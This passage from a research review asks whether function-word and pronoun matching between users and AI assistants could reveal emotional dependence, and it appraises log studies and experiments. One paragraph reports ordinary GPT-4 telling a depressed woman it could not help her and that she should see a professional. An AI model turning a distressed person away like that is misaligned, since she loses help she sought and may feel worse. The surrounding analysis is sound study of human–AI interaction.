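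Power also gives people a reason to match that has little to do with affection. In *Characterising the Linguistic Chameleon* (Muir and colleagues, 2016), people with less power came across as more attractive and easier to get on with when they accommodated more. A junior employee may therefore benefit from sounding like the boss without liking the boss. The evidence that people generally accommodate those with more power is less secure. Litterer and colleagues count the re-analysis of the Supreme Court hearings among those that reversed earlier findings about power. They also list null results for leadership, team performance and success in negotiation.

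The evidence on groups is a little more consistent for cohesion than for performance. Gonzales and colleagues (2010), in *Language Style Matching as a Predictor of Social Dynamics in Small Groups*, studied 324 people in 70 small groups. Groups of strangers who matched more while working on a difficult task were more cohesive and did better at it. *Linguistic indicators of social dynamics in small groups*, a thesis, measured cohesion by how attracted members felt to their group. Matching was again associated with cohesion, but not with performance.

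A study of an online community found the opposite. Gregory and Piff (2021), in *Finding uncommon ground*, compared the style of each of 1,891 posts by 432 members of a neo-Nazi forum with that of all the others. They expected people who had been members longer or posted more to sound more like the group, but matching fell slightly with both measures. Half the posts had 51 words or fewer, so the individual scores were noisy, and matching a whole forum is different from matching a conversation partner. Even so, this is one of the few studies that relate matching to heavy use of an online service.

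Friendships provide better evidence of lasting convergence. One study examined essays that a complete cohort of 285 students wrote at two points in time, along with 1.7 million Yelp reviews by about 160,000 people. People with similar styles were more likely to become and remain friends, and friends then became more alike in style. The essays and reviews were not replies to friends, so turn-by-turn priming cannot directly explain the similarity. This supports comparing a user's writing with a fixed sample over several months. However, friends also share news, places and other friends, which could affect how they both write.

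### Therapy and one-sided conversation

Psychotherapy is probably the closest human parallel to confiding in an assistant, since one person talks about their troubles and the other is there to help. Therapists call the quality of the working bond between therapist and client the alliance, and it is one of the better predictors of whether treatment helps. If style matching measured the alliance, therapists could track it without constantly asking clients to fill in forms.

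*Therapist–Client Language Matching* (Borelli, Sohn et al., 2019) measured style matching between therapists and seven mothers with a history of drug dependence, using four of their twelve therapy sessions. Mothers with more relationship problems matched less with the therapist early on, and less early matching was associated with more distress after treatment. Matching also fell on average over the course of treatment, which the researchers had predicted because the relationship was ending. With seven people, a simple correlation must exceed about .75 to be statistically significant, so the study is useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses.

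Other therapy findings are mixed. Borelli and colleagues cite an earlier study in which more matching went with higher ratings of the therapist's empathy. A larger analysis of 872 session transcripts from 74 clients linked a measure of linguistic synchrony to the quality of the relationship and the outcome of treatment. *Reciprocal language style matching in psychotherapy research* followed one client through seven sessions, in which matching predicted how often observers saw ruptures, moments when the alliance breaks down.

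The Language Log post suggests another explanation, that language style matching (LSM) may measure how symmetrical a conversation is. Two people on a good date take turns asking questions and telling stories, so their function words come out alike even if neither adapts to the other. On a bad date, one person may lecture while the other says very little.

When someone confides in an assistant, the conversation is lopsided from the start, and it may become more so as the user opens up. Suppose personal pronouns make up 6% of an assistant's words and 8% of a user's, which gives an LSM of .86 for that category. If the user then begins to write about her loneliness and her pronouns rise to 14%, the score falls to .60. She has become more open with the assistant, and perhaps more attached to it, but researchers usually read a lower score as a sign of distance.

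### What "I" and "we" add

Pronouns can be informative without any matching, because researchers can compare how often one person writes "I" or "we" with that person's mood or relationships. LIWC grew out of this kind of work on individual writing. *The Psychological Meaning of Words* (Tausczik and Pennebaker, 2010) recounts that in the 1980s Pennebaker's team asked people to write about emotional upheavals, found that their physical health later improved, and wanted to know which features of the stories were associated with the improvement.

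The best-tested finding is that people with more symptoms of depression use "I", "me" and "my" slightly more. *A meta-analysis of correlations between depression and first person singular pronoun use* (Edwards and Holtzman, 2017) combined 21 studies, with 3,758 people in total, and found a correlation of .13. *Depression, Negative Emotionality, and Self-Referential Language* (Tackman et al., 2019) pooled data on 4,754 people from six laboratories and found .10. That correlation shrank considerably after accounting for a general tendency towards negative emotion, so "I" seems to be a sign of distress more than of depression. It also disappeared in impersonal writing, so counting "I" in requests to fix a spreadsheet would probably reveal nothing about the user's mood.

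*Meta-analytic evidence that we-talk predicts relationship and personal functioning in romantic couples* (Karan, Rosenthal and Robbins, 2019) combined 30 studies with about 5,300 participants and found that people in couples who say "we" more tend to have better relationships and better health. LSM cannot detect this because it puts "we", "you" and "I" into one category, personal pronouns, as the Language Log discussion shows, so a couple could replace every "you" with "we" without changing their score.

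The meaning of a pronoun also depends on who uses it and where. In an earlier analysis of couples' instant messages, Slatcher, Vazire and Pennebaker found that relationships were more likely to last when the woman used "I" more, even though the word goes with distress in another setting. In *A natural language processing approach reveals first-person pronoun usage and non-fluency*, a study of therapy sessions with 28 patients, patients rated the alliance lower when the therapist said "we" more (r = −.45). The link was strongest in the 15 patients with personality disorders. Perhaps "we" can sound presumptuous from a therapist, or perhaps therapists use it more when the relationship is already in trouble.

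Status also affects pronouns. *Pronoun Use Reflects Standings in Social Hierarchies* (Kacewicz, Pennebaker and colleagues, 2014) found across five studies that people of higher rank use "I" less and "we" and "you" more. Someone who writes "I" often may therefore be distressed, of lower rank than the reader, or answering questions about themselves. In the therapy study, the share of "I" words was seven percentage points higher for patients than for therapists, as expected when patients are there to talk about their lives.

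Of the pronoun studies, the break-up research is the closest to what a monitor would do, because it followed the same people over time. *Language left behind on social media exposes the emotional and cognitive costs of a romantic breakup* (Seraj, Blackburn and Pennebaker, 2021) analysed about a million posts by 6,803 Reddit users who had written about a break-up. Their language began to change about three months before the break-up, changed most in the week it happened, and took about six months to return to normal. They used "I" more often and wrote less formally and analytically, even in groups that weren't about relationships.

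"We" became more frequent too, although it is normally a sign that a couple is doing well. People whose relationships are ending presumably write "we" because they are going over what happened. The study shows that a major emotional event can affect ordinary writing, but the researchers already knew that everyone in it had been through a break-up. Without that knowledge, it is much harder to infer the cause of a rise in "I", which might be a break-up, a bereavement or a new habit of keeping a diary.

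Most of these correlations are of very little use for judging one person. The last column of the table gives the chance that someone in the upper half on the word measure is also in the upper half on the outcome, assuming both are roughly normally distributed. If the measure were unrelated to the outcome, the chance would be 50%.

| Word measure and outcome | Sample | Correlation | Variation shared | Chance of upper half |
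|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style matching and commitment | 383 couples | .05 | 0.3% | 52% |
| Style matching and satisfaction | 383 couples | .10 | 1% | 53% |
| "I" and depression (Tackman) | 4,754 people | .10 | 1% | 53% |
| "I" and depression (Edwards and Holtzman) | 3,758 people | .13 | 1.7% | 54% |
| Therapist's "we" and a weaker alliance | 28 patients | .45 | 20% | 65% |

The one large correlation comes from by far the smallest sample, and its confidence interval runs from about .09 to .71. The researchers also picked it from the correlations for a larger set of language features, and selecting results this way tends to exaggerate their size.

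### Outcomes that take two people

Researchers call a measure validated when its scores correlate with something else they care about. For style matching, this has nearly always been an outcome that depends on both people, such as whether they agree to a second date or stay together as a couple. Ireland and colleagues expected matching to predict such outcomes because it should reflect how much each partner tries to engage the other and how much the other reciprocates.

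An assistant responds to everyone and does not leave, so any predictive value the score got from detecting a partner's waning interest is lost. The score could then only tell us about the user's side, and none of these studies used one-sided emotional dependence as an outcome. The break-up study comes closest, since a person can go on needing someone who has left, but it measured people's language after the loss, not their dependence on the former partner.

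People also match language that isn't addressed to them in particular. In the University of Texas at Austin's *What Mimicking One's Language Style May Mean About the Relationship* (2010), Pennebaker describes how people come out of a film talking like its characters, or finish a book sounding like its author. Bierstetel and colleagues cite research in which students matched the style of written questions when they answered them. Reading an assistant's replies is more like these situations than like a speed date, and the students' matching would not suggest emotional dependence.

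It is unclear whether dependence should raise or lower the style-matching score. Borelli and colleagues cite studies in which more securely attached children matched more with their parents, while the mothers with the most troubled relationships matched least with their therapists. If people who become dependent on an assistant resemble those mothers, those in the most trouble could have the lowest scores.

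## Who adapts to whom when people talk with assistants?

In the chat logs researchers have studied, the assistant does most of the adapting. Users also adapt, at about the same rate as people adapt to each other, and in long conversations their use of "I" and "you" slowly becomes more like the assistant's. A tool that monitors for emotional dependence would need to detect this small change in the user's language despite the larger change in the assistant's.

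Blevins scored both users and assistants with the directional measure, which captures how much more often a speaker uses a type of word right after the other has used it. Blevins sampled up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages from WildChat, a public collection of chats that people shared in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. Each conversation had two to ten exchanges with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. For a baseline, Blevins used two English collections of conversations between people, one of everyday dialogues from language learning (DailyDialog) and one of technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system.

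| Who is replying (English) | Function words, mean | Negations | Common nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to its user | .068 | .213 | .442 |
| User to ChatGPT | .035 | .081 | .141 |
| DailyDialog speakers | .036 | −.005 | .132 |
| Ubuntu, person asking for help | .022 | .012 | .104 |
| Ubuntu, person helping | .020 | .011 | .103 |

ChatGPT scored about twice as high as its users on function words. It also scored higher in the other seven languages, by up to 213%. The gap was even larger for nouns, but much of that comes from answering questions, since a question about a file gets a reply about files.

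Negations account for 44% of the English gap in function words. Without them, ChatGPT's mean falls to .050 and the users' mean to .029, so the assistant still adapts more, but by a smaller margin. The users' mean stays between the two human baselines, which become .041 for DailyDialog and about .023 for Ubuntu.

Blevins concludes that people accommodate a fluent chatbot the same way they would another person. An earlier study had found a difference and attributed it to the bots' incoherent replies. Blevins's conclusion is plausible, but the scores are too rough to establish it. The directional score shrinks when a partner uses a type of word in nearly every message, as ChatGPT does with articles because its replies are long. Users could therefore be reacting more strongly to ChatGPT than to a person and still get a similar score. Message length could also distort the users' scores in the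 other direction.

The assistant's adaptation probably has little to do with approval or rapport. Blevins and colleagues had sixteen versions of the open models Gemma 3 and Llama 3 take over one speaker's part in existing human dialogues. In 79% of comparisons with the original lines, the models reused significantly more of the previous speaker's words than the human had. The researchers suggest that models do this because training on complete documents, many by a single author, teaches them to continue in the style they are given. Models with further training to follow instructions mostly converged less, and larger models perhaps slightly less, so the two-to-one ratio may not hold for later assistants.

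### A fast assistant and a slow user

Chen and colleagues also used WildChat, studying 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o that each had at least five exchanges. In their within-versus-between comparison, the extra similarity to the actual partner was 1.8 times as large for the assistant's messages (.068) as for the users' (.037).

The two sides also differed in timing. GPT-4o's first reply had an extra similarity of .171 to the user's opening message. Over the next ten replies, its extra similarity averaged .068 and did not grow. The users' extra similarity rose from about .02 to about .055 by the tenth turn. A style-matching score would therefore start high because of the assistant, and only the slow rise after that would carry any information about the user.

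The early burst may not be a fixed habit of GPT-4o. In *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025) had two GPT-4o agents talk with each other, and the agents' sentence structures gradually became more alike throughout the conversation. However, that study measured grammar rather than function words, and neither partner was human. Chen and colleagues also note that some WildChat users may have used custom instructions or memory, which could make a first reply fit unusually well.

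Only two of the ten word categories, "you" and "I", account for the users' drift. Users' rates of both words moved towards GPT-4o's pattern of few "I"s and a moderate number of "you"s. The effects over nine turns were small (d = .22 for "you" and d = .14 for "I"). The gap in "you" narrowed by about 0.7 percentage points more than it did with random messages, or roughly one word in every eight messages of median length. Articles, prepositions, conjunctions, negations and hedges showed no reliable change. Neither did "we", which is associated with better relationships in couples.

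Chen and colleagues see this pattern as evidence against simple priming, because GPT-4o's replies are full of articles and prepositions that should have primed users just as well. They concede that priming might be stronger for socially important words. The pattern is consistent with both growing closeness and a change in how users present themselves, but the study measured neither.

The slopes also varied widely between conversations. Similarity rose in 50.2% of them, and the published test implies that the slopes had a standard deviation nearly ten times their mean. Since about half the slopes were negative but the mean was positive, the rises must have been larger on average than the falls. Perhaps a minority of users really do converge, as someone monitoring for dependence would hope, but a few noisy conversations would produce the same pattern.

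There is weak evidence that drift depends on the topic. It was absent in coding and factual questions but occurred at twice the overall rate in a mixed group of 626 conversations that included casual chat and role-play. Tasks such as coding may leave little room for a personal style. Only 22 conversations were requests for advice, the category closest to confiding in an assistant. They showed no drift, but the sample is far too small to show whether people converge when they talk about their troubles.

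### Why the two studies disagree about change

Blevins found no general tendency for users or ChatGPT to echo each other more as a conversation went on. The study measured 32 trends, covering two speakers and two types of words in each of eight languages. Ten were significant, but some were increases and others were decreases. Russian speakers and ChatGPT echoed each other's function words more over time, while Portuguese speakers and ChatGPT did so less. In English, the users' trend was slightly negative and could easily have been due to chance.

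This is partly because the two studies measure different things. As the earlier comparison showed, a user can echo the assistant at a constant rate while her overall style becomes more like the assistant's.

The choice of word categories also affects which shifts a study can detect. Blevins used LIWC's single category for personal pronouns and recorded only whether a message contained one. If a user switches from "I need a recipe" to "Can you find a recipe?", both messages get the same score because each contains a personal pronoun. Chen and colleagues measured the rates of "I" and "you" separately, which let them detect the only shift they found. In a smaller sample of 499 conversations with GPT-3.5, they estimated the same growth per turn as with GPT-4o, but it was not statistically significant.

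The conversations also differed in length. The English ones in Blevins's sample averaged six exchanges and those with GPT-4o averaged about 18, although the analysis covered only the first ten turns on each side. People who have longer conversations may differ from those who stop early. Within the GPT-4o sample, length was unrelated to similarity (r = .01), which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

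### Evidence from other logs

Both studies found that the assistant adapts more than the user, but both used WildChat, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared WildChat with logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. WildChat users resembled the most active Copilot users and did a lot of programming and creative writing. Many of the later WildChat prompts were templates that people appeared to be submitting in bulk. WildChat users are therefore a poor stand-in for people who use an assistant mainly for company.

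*Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, a paper presented in August 2026, analysed 148,484 conversations from mainland China and Hong Kong and also found that the AI adapted more than the user did. Meaning converged in about 77% of the conversations, but language diverged in about 57%, so a user and an assistant can settle on a shared topic while their styles move apart. Language, location, emoji use and talk of friends were among the factors related to convergence, so a convergence score that is normal in one place or for one kind of conversation may be unusual in another.

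*Convergence, Reciprocity, and Asymmetry* (Chang and Wang, 2025) studied 1,500 users from 75 countries who talked with models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. It used a Granger test, which checks whether one speaker's past language helps predict the other's next message beyond what the other's own past language predicts. The study grouped the users' countries by cultural traits and tested more than 100 word categories for each group. Across the groups, the user's language helped predict the model's in 47% to 81% of categories, and the model's helped predict the user's in 18% to 46%. About 5% of categories would pass by chance, so users seem to respond to the model.

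The differences between cultures are harder to interpret, because a group with more conversations will produce more statistically significant results even if its members adapt no more than anyone else. Users from the countries that scored highest on "indulgence", or freedom to enjoy life, adapted in 46% of categories, compared with 19% for the lowest-scoring countries.

Chang and Wang also report that style matching increases as conversations go on, based on 58 of 98 categories that "converged". However, they counted a category as converging if its matching rose faster than the average across categories. Roughly half would pass that test even if matching were not rising at all. They also did not compare users with random partners, and the conversations averaged only about 3.4 exchanges. The result adds little to the evidence for growing similarity, though the finding that models adapt more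 than users is better supported.

### Experiments and newer models

Researchers cannot tell from logs alone what would have happened if the assistant had written differently. Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mind the Style* by randomly assigning 312 people to a friendly or a direct version of a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. Participants had eight minutes to find an embassy on a map with the chatbot's help. The friendly version wrote longer and warmer messages, but its users did not. On a more general measure of writing style, users were also no closer to the version they had talked with.

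Some word categories did correlate. Users whose chatbot used more personal pronouns also used more themselves (.306), as with "I" specifically (.290). The correlation was negative for conjunctions (−.228). Numbers had the strongest correlation among the grammatical categories (.386), which probably reflects shared directions more than social adjustment. These correlations also cannot show who adapted, because the chatbot was replying to the users' messages.

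Personal pronouns correlated at .457 in the direct group, while no pronoun correlation in the friendly group survived correction for multiple tests. If matching followed warmth, the correlations should have been stronger with the friendly chatbot. The result shows that people can find a chatbot friendly without starting to write like it, though a few minutes of asking for directions is a poor model of emotional reliance.

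*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, the newest model in these studies, in October 2025. Partners took turns describing abstract figures for each other to identify. Over 50 rounds, two people typically settle on a short nickname for a figure, such as "the ice skater". The researchers measured the word overlap between each description and the pair's previous description of the same figure. Overlap started at about .23 for both human pairs and people paired with GPT-5. By the last ten rounds, it had reached .43 for human pairs but only .30 for mixed pairs.

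People often proposed nicknames that GPT-5 did not take up. In a second experiment, instructions to write short, humanlike descriptions did not significantly increase the overlap, and the mixed pairs still lagged behind. These results can be consistent with ChatGPT's very high score for nouns in the WildChat logs, because repeating a noun from the message just received is easier than agreeing on a name and still using it ten rounds later. An assistant could therefore repeat many of a user's nouns while rarely settling on shared names.

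These experiments don't show whether users' slow pronoun drift also occurs with newer assistants. The log studies that measured the drift used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and assistants have changed a lot since then. A company could repeat the analysis on its current logs, but would need to do so again after each major update.

### Change over months

Emotional dependence develops over weeks or months, so changes within one conversation are at best indirect evidence of it. Hicke and Tomlinson followed 11,905 Copilot users who appeared to be new for up to six months in 2024. These users' habits barely changed, and their average sentence length, which the researchers treated as a measure of complexity, rose by 6% to 10%. Across all users the increase was about three times as large, mainly because people who joined later wrote differently from the start.

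Differences between light and heavy users were about ten times larger than the changes within individuals, and they were present early on. A company that compared its heaviest users with everyone else might therefore conclude that heavy use had caused their distinctive style, when those users had written that way from the beginning.

Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, found similarly stable habits in nearly 140,000 WildChat sessions from 7,955 users. In the first message of each session, they separated the wording of the request from its content, so "please write" counted but "a poem about autumn" did not. Most users settled on two to four ways of phrasing requests within about five sessions.

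Pronoun use was one of these habits. Among the more regular users, those who used "I" when wording a request during their first five sessions did so in 23% of later sessions, compared with 4% for those who had not. The figures for "you" were 26% and 4.3%. The odds of using either word fell by less than 0.1% per session, or about 7% over 100 sessions. The decline would probably have been larger if users were steadily adopting the assistant's sparing use of "I".

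Users' phrasings also didn't become more alike, as they should have if everyone was converging on the same assistant's style. The average distance between different users' phrasings stayed at about .156, while the distance between one user's successive phrasings was .08 to .11.

This evidence counts against a strong general drift, but it leaves open whether dependent users drift. Neither study measured users' similarity to the assistant. Zhu and colleagues examined only opening requests, which users write before reading any replies in that conversation, and identified users by internet address, which can confuse one person with another. Hicke and Tomlinson point out that users may change in different directions that cancel out in an average. If 2% of users converged strongly and the rest stayed the same, neither study would be likely to detect it.

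Two other findings show changes that a monitor could misread. Users varied their phrasing more after moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so a product update can look like a change in the user. They also phrased requests for emotional support differently from other requests, so someone who starts asking about her marriage as well as her spreadsheets may change her average style without becoming closer to the assistant.

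### Warming up

Chen and colleagues compared the GPT-4o conversations with 500 recorded phone calls between strangers in the Switchboard collection. People said "I" less as the conversation went on in both, and the decline per turn was larger on the phone. The decline may occur because speakers talk about themselves less once they have introduced themselves and said what they want, rather than because of closeness.

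In phone conversations, both speakers use "I" less as they talk, so the gap between them does not close. GPT-4o rarely uses "I" from the start, so a user whose rate of "I" falls only because they are settling into the conversation still gets closer to GPT-4o's rate. Over nine turns, users' rate of "I" fell by about half a percentage point, close to the size of their measured convergence on "I".

Warming up should not explain all of that convergence, though. A user who says "I" less becomes more similar to GPT-4o's messages to everyone, and the comparison with random messages is designed to remove that kind of change. Warming up therefore explains a rise in raw similarity better than it explains a growing gap between the user's similarity to her own assistant's messages and her similarity to random ones. A monitor that compared each user's monthly writing with a fixed sample of assistant prose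 would not remove the effect of warming up. If a user's conversations got longer, more of her words would come from later turns, her average rate of "I" would fall, and she would appear to be converging.

Users may also relax into their normal way of writing. Chen and colleagues cite a study of customer service chats in which people's first messages to an AI were 14.5% less polite and 5.3% less grammatically fluent than their first messages to a human. If a person starts with clipped commands and later writes in ordinary sentences, her writing will become more like a polished assistant's, even if she is only writing as she would to anyone else.

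The phone calls do not provide a clean human baseline for the rest of the drift. Speakers' function words were less similar to their own partner's than to a random stranger's, and became slightly less similar over time. But spoken turns are short, and many are a listener's "yeah" or "right" during the other person's story. Chen and colleagues say researchers need a comparison with written conversations between people before they can attribute the difference to talking with an AI.

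### When opening up looks like pulling away

Users who confide in an assistant usually write about themselves and so use "I" more, while assistants rarely write about themselves. *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"* (2026) compared how people in online communities and AI models told to sound like peers replied to caregivers. "I" words made up 4.2% of the human replies, but 1.7% of those from a Llama model, 0.9% from MedGemma and 0.2% from a GPT model. The models also used "we" far less than people did, and "you" about twice as often.

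This gap makes the problem of lopsided conversations worse. If 1% of an assistant's words are "I" words, and a user's share rises from 6% to 9% as she confides more during a bad month, their style-matching score for that category falls from .29 to .20, even though she may be becoming more dependent.

The directional measure can also understate how much a speaker adapts, because a category that already appears in nearly all of her messages can't become much more frequent. Someone who constantly talks about herself, for example, will hardly seem to respond to the assistant.

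Talking with an AI may itself encourage self-reference. In *Human Alignment*, people playing a cooperative word game used more self-referential language with a language model than with another person, and their beliefs about their partner also affected how they adapted. More self-reference would make users' language less like that of an assistant that says little about itself, while warming up to the assistant would make it more similar. The two effects could cancel out, or either could dominate, depending on the user and the length of the conversation.

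Dropping pronouns from the score would avoid this problem, but "I" and "you" are the only words on which Chen and colleagues found users converging. A monitor would work better if it tracked each pronoun separately and recorded whether the user's rate rose or fell. But it would then measure self-disclosure as much as convergence, and a rise in "I" is only weakly related to distress.

### Companions that say "I" and "we"

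A companion app can give its character a personal history, moods and a habit of talking about itself, which can reverse the direction in which the matching score moves. The table shows the score for "I" when the same user's rate of using the word rises from 6% to 9%. The rate in the middle row is close to that of human peers in the caregiver study, and the companion's rate is invented.

| Partner's rate of "I" | User at 6% | User at 9% | Apparent change |
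|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, 1% | .29 | .20 | Diverging |
| Human peer, 4% | .80 | .62 | Diverging |
| Talkative companion, 8% | .86 | .94 | Converging |

This user's extra self-disclosure lowers the score when the partner's rate is below about 7.3% (the square root of 6 × 9) and raises it when the partner's rate is higher. If a company changed a character's rate from 1% to 8%, the score of a user who stayed at 6% would rise from .29 to .86.

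A persona's description does not reliably predict which pronouns it will use. In *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025), a pilot trial with Afghan women, a chatbot designed as a supportive listener said "we" about half as often as ordinary GPT-4. The women's language did not differ significantly between the two groups, though with 20 people in each, the trial could have detected only a large difference. *A Linguistic Comparison between Human and ChatGPT-Generated Conversations* (2024) found that dialogues written by ChatGPT contained more "we" and "you" than human ones, and less "I", so the supportive chatbot's low rate of "we" is not a constant of AI writing.

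Users may not write like their companion chatbots, even in intimate conversations. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) describes conversations, many of them romantic or erotic, in which users wrote tersely and sometimes rudely, with words such as "ok", "bro" and "wtf". The chatbots replied in richer and more affectionate language. A low matching score in such a conversation would be weak evidence of how much the user wanted or needed the conversation.

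"We" may be a better sign of attachment than "I" when it refers to the user and the companion, as in "we should watch that together", but LIWC counts the word regardless of whom it refers to. Suppose "we" makes up 1% of a companion's words and 0.2% of a user's. The user then starts writing about her marriage, with sentences such as "we argued again last night", and her rate rises to 0.8%. Her matching score for "we" rises from .33 to .89, although every added "we" refers to her and her husband.

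## Does style matching with a chatbot go with harm or benefit?

Studies have not consistently linked style or emotional matching in chatbot conversations to harm or benefit. They have compared matching with several user outcomes, including distress, satisfaction and feelings of closeness. In one trial, high matching scores went with relief from anxiety and depression, while in one experiment people were less satisfied with a chatbot that tried to copy their style. None of these studies measured emotional dependence, and in several the chatbot did most of the matching.

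### Matching and relief from distress

The best evidence of benefit comes from the pilot trial with Afghan women, *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression*. The researchers randomly assigned 60 women with low or moderate well-being to ordinary GPT-4, GPT-4 instructed to be a supportive listener, or a waiting list. Women in the two chatbot groups talked about their problems in English for about an hour. All three groups filled in a questionnaire on anxiety and depression, scored from 0 to 42, at the start and again a week after the conversations.

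| Group (20 women each) | Distress before | Distress after | Change | Mean LSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive listener | 19.65 | 17.05 | −2.60 | .75 |
| Ordinary GPT-4 | 17.35 | 20.50 | +3.15 | .69 |
| Waiting list | 18.55 | 20.20 | +1.65 | – |

Among the 40 women who chatted, language style matching (LSM) correlated at −.35 with the change in distress (95% confidence interval about −.60 to −.04). The researchers conclude that women whose conversations had more matching improved more. However, they do not define "change" for this correlation, and elsewhere they subtract the later score from the earlier one. If they did that here, the correlation would mean that women with more matching improved less. Their reading is still more likely, because the group with more matching was also the group that improved.

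Part of the correlation comes from pooling women who talked with two different chatbots. Conversations with the supportive listener had more matching and better results. Those two differences would produce a correlation of about −.17 even if matching were unrelated to improvement within each group. Adjusting for which chatbot each woman used would leave a correlation of about −.22, which could easily be due to chance in a sample this small.

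The chatbots also differed in ways more important than their function words. In the study's example, ordinary GPT-4 told a woman who felt depressed that it couldn't give her the help she needed and that she should talk to a professional or someone she trusted. The supportive listener also recommended a professional, but it offered to keep her company and invited her to go on. Being turned away might well make someone feel worse, even if the reply closely matched her style.

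The chatbots probably also caused the difference in matching, since the women's own language was similar in both groups. Neither chatbot kept earlier messages in memory, so each reply could adapt only to the latest message. Average matching in both groups was below the .87 to .89 that Borelli and colleagues found between therapists and clients, perhaps because the women were writing in a second language.

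Someone who feels relief after one conversation could still become dependent later, because the comfort gives her a reason to come back. But a monitor that treated high matching as a warning would have flagged the women who were, on average, getting better.

### When the chatbot copies the user

If matching itself comforts people, they should prefer a chatbot that copies their style. Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, tested this with 162 American adults, who each chatted with a companion chatbot for ten minutes. For about half, the chatbot kept to a friendly, moderately formal style. For the others, before each reply, a program counted the function words in the user's last five messages and used the result to give the chatbot a style instruction, such as to sound casual and sociable.

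People who talked with the imitating chatbot were less satisfied (p = .009) and found it less personal (p = .046) and less humanlike (p = .022). Rapport (p = .093) and trust (p = .056) did not differ significantly. Imitation therefore failed to raise rapport, but the experiment did not establish that imitation lowered it. Brandt and Wang tested seven outcomes, and even the satisfaction result narrowly misses significance after a strict correction for that many tests.

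Giving users some control over the chatbot's picture had a clearer effect on rapport. People who designed the picture rated their rapport at 3.96 out of 5, compared with 3.53 for those who picked a ready-made one. Neither group differed significantly from people who saw no picture.

Users thought that the chatbot with the fixed style adapted to them more than the one that imitated their style (4.14 against 3.74 out of 5). Brandt and Wang suspect that the imitating chatbot changed its style so often that it seemed to have no stable character, but they did not test this.

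The experiment was also a weak test of matching itself, because average LSM did not differ significantly between the two groups. LSM fell over the conversation with the fixed-style chatbot and held steadier with the imitator, so matching declined in the more satisfied group.

Copying a user's personality may work better than copying function words. *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which each participant talked with two versions of GPT-4 or GPT-4.1. Participants knew they were talking with an AI, and in the first two experiments they were asked to judge whether they would get along with it if it were a real person. Afterwards they rated, among other things, how similar they felt to it and whether it had understood them.

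In the first experiment, with 89 people, one version wrote like an anxious person and the other like a calm one. Participants felt more affinity with the calm version overall, but the more anxious they were, the more affinity they felt with the anxious one (a rank correlation of .30). In the second, with 97 people, extroverts felt more affinity with an extroverted version (.28), but introverts did not feel more affinity with an introverted one.

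The third experiment gave each of 100 people two chatbots, one with their own scores on five broad personality traits and one with those scores reversed. About 64% felt more affinity with the one that mirrored them. However, the mirroring chatbot also wrote much more positive messages. Someone who describes herself as warm and cheerful would get one warm, cheerful chatbot and one cold, gloomy one, and might prefer the first simply because it is better company. As this would predict, the preference was strongest among agreeable and extroverted people. This explanation fits the first experiment less well, because anxious people there warmed to the gloomier chatbot.

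In all three experiments, the similarity came from instructions the researchers had written in advance. In the first two, they limited the chatbot's memory to the latest eight turns so that it would not drift toward the participant's language. The results show that people can like a chatbot that resembles them, but they don't show that growing similarity in a chat log is a sign of liking.

### When the user follows the chatbot

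The same experiments provide some evidence about how users adapt to a chatbot's tone. Castiello and colleagues set the chatbot's personality, so they could compare how the same person wrote to two chatbots with different tones. In the first experiment, participants sent more negative messages to the anxious version and more positive ones to the calm version. The difference in negative messages tended to be larger for more anxious participants (a correlation of .28).

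Participants' tone also followed the chatbot's in the third experiment. It did not in the second, even though extroverts in that experiment felt more affinity with the extroverted version. People can therefore feel affinity with a chatbot without matching its tone.

Matching someone's tone is also different from adopting their style. A person who reads "I'm so nervous about tomorrow" may answer with a worried or sympathetic message without changing how they use articles or pronouns. An anxious person may have more worries to share once the chatbot raises the subject. A monitor that measured emotional matching might therefore misclassify anxiety as attachment.

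Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, had 492 students in Germany exchange answers to a series of questions with an unfamiliar partner. The students didn't know that the partner's answers had been written in advance, some by real people and others by Google's PaLM 2 model playing fictional students. Because the partner's answers were fixed, only the students could adapt. They answered each question before reading the partner's answer to it, so that answer could only influence their responses to later questions.

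Among students who discussed personal topics with a partner they believed was human, those who read the AI's answers felt closer to their partner than those who read human answers (4.48 against 3.85 on a nine-point scale). The AI's answers also contained more self-disclosure, measured by using LIWC to count words about the self, emotions and social life.

Three correlations among these 164 students bear directly on what a monitor could infer:

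- Students disclosed slightly more when their partner disclosed more (.18).
- They felt closer to partners who disclosed more (.24).
- Their own disclosure was not reliably related to how close they felt (.12, with a confidence interval from −.04 to .27).

In their discussion, the researchers describe all of these links as present, but the third was not statistically significant. Students followed their partner's language, but their own language was a poor indicator of their feelings. The first two correlations are also less certain than a sample of 164 students suggests, because the students read only 12 different sets of answers.

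Kleinert and colleagues also told some students that their partner was an AI, whether or not this was true. These students felt less close to their partner than those who believed they had a human partner (3.72 against 4.17), but their self-disclosure scores were almost identical. They wrote shorter answers, averaging 182 words in total against 198. Across both groups, people who wrote more felt closer (.26), and length was a better sign of closeness in this study than word choice.

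A chatbot's style can also affect users who do not adopt it, as in the map experiment by Derner and colleagues. People were more satisfied with the friendly chatbot than with the direct one, and they found the embassy more often with it. However, people who followed written directions without a chatbot did best, so friendliness was not essential for the task.

Other changes in a user's writing can accompany a benefit. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (Chiang, Laban and Gunes, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that compared an empathetic chatbot with a neutral one. People who talked with the empathetic version wrote longer and more positive messages and reported a greater improvement in mood. People in a better mood have an obvious reason to write more cheerfully, though a monitor might interpret their messages as growing attachment.

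Chiang and colleagues found that about 91% of what students confided to a robot running GPT-3.5 fitted topics people also raised with therapists. They removed common function words before the analysis, so the result concerns what students disclosed, not whether their style changed.

### Mirroring that might cause harm

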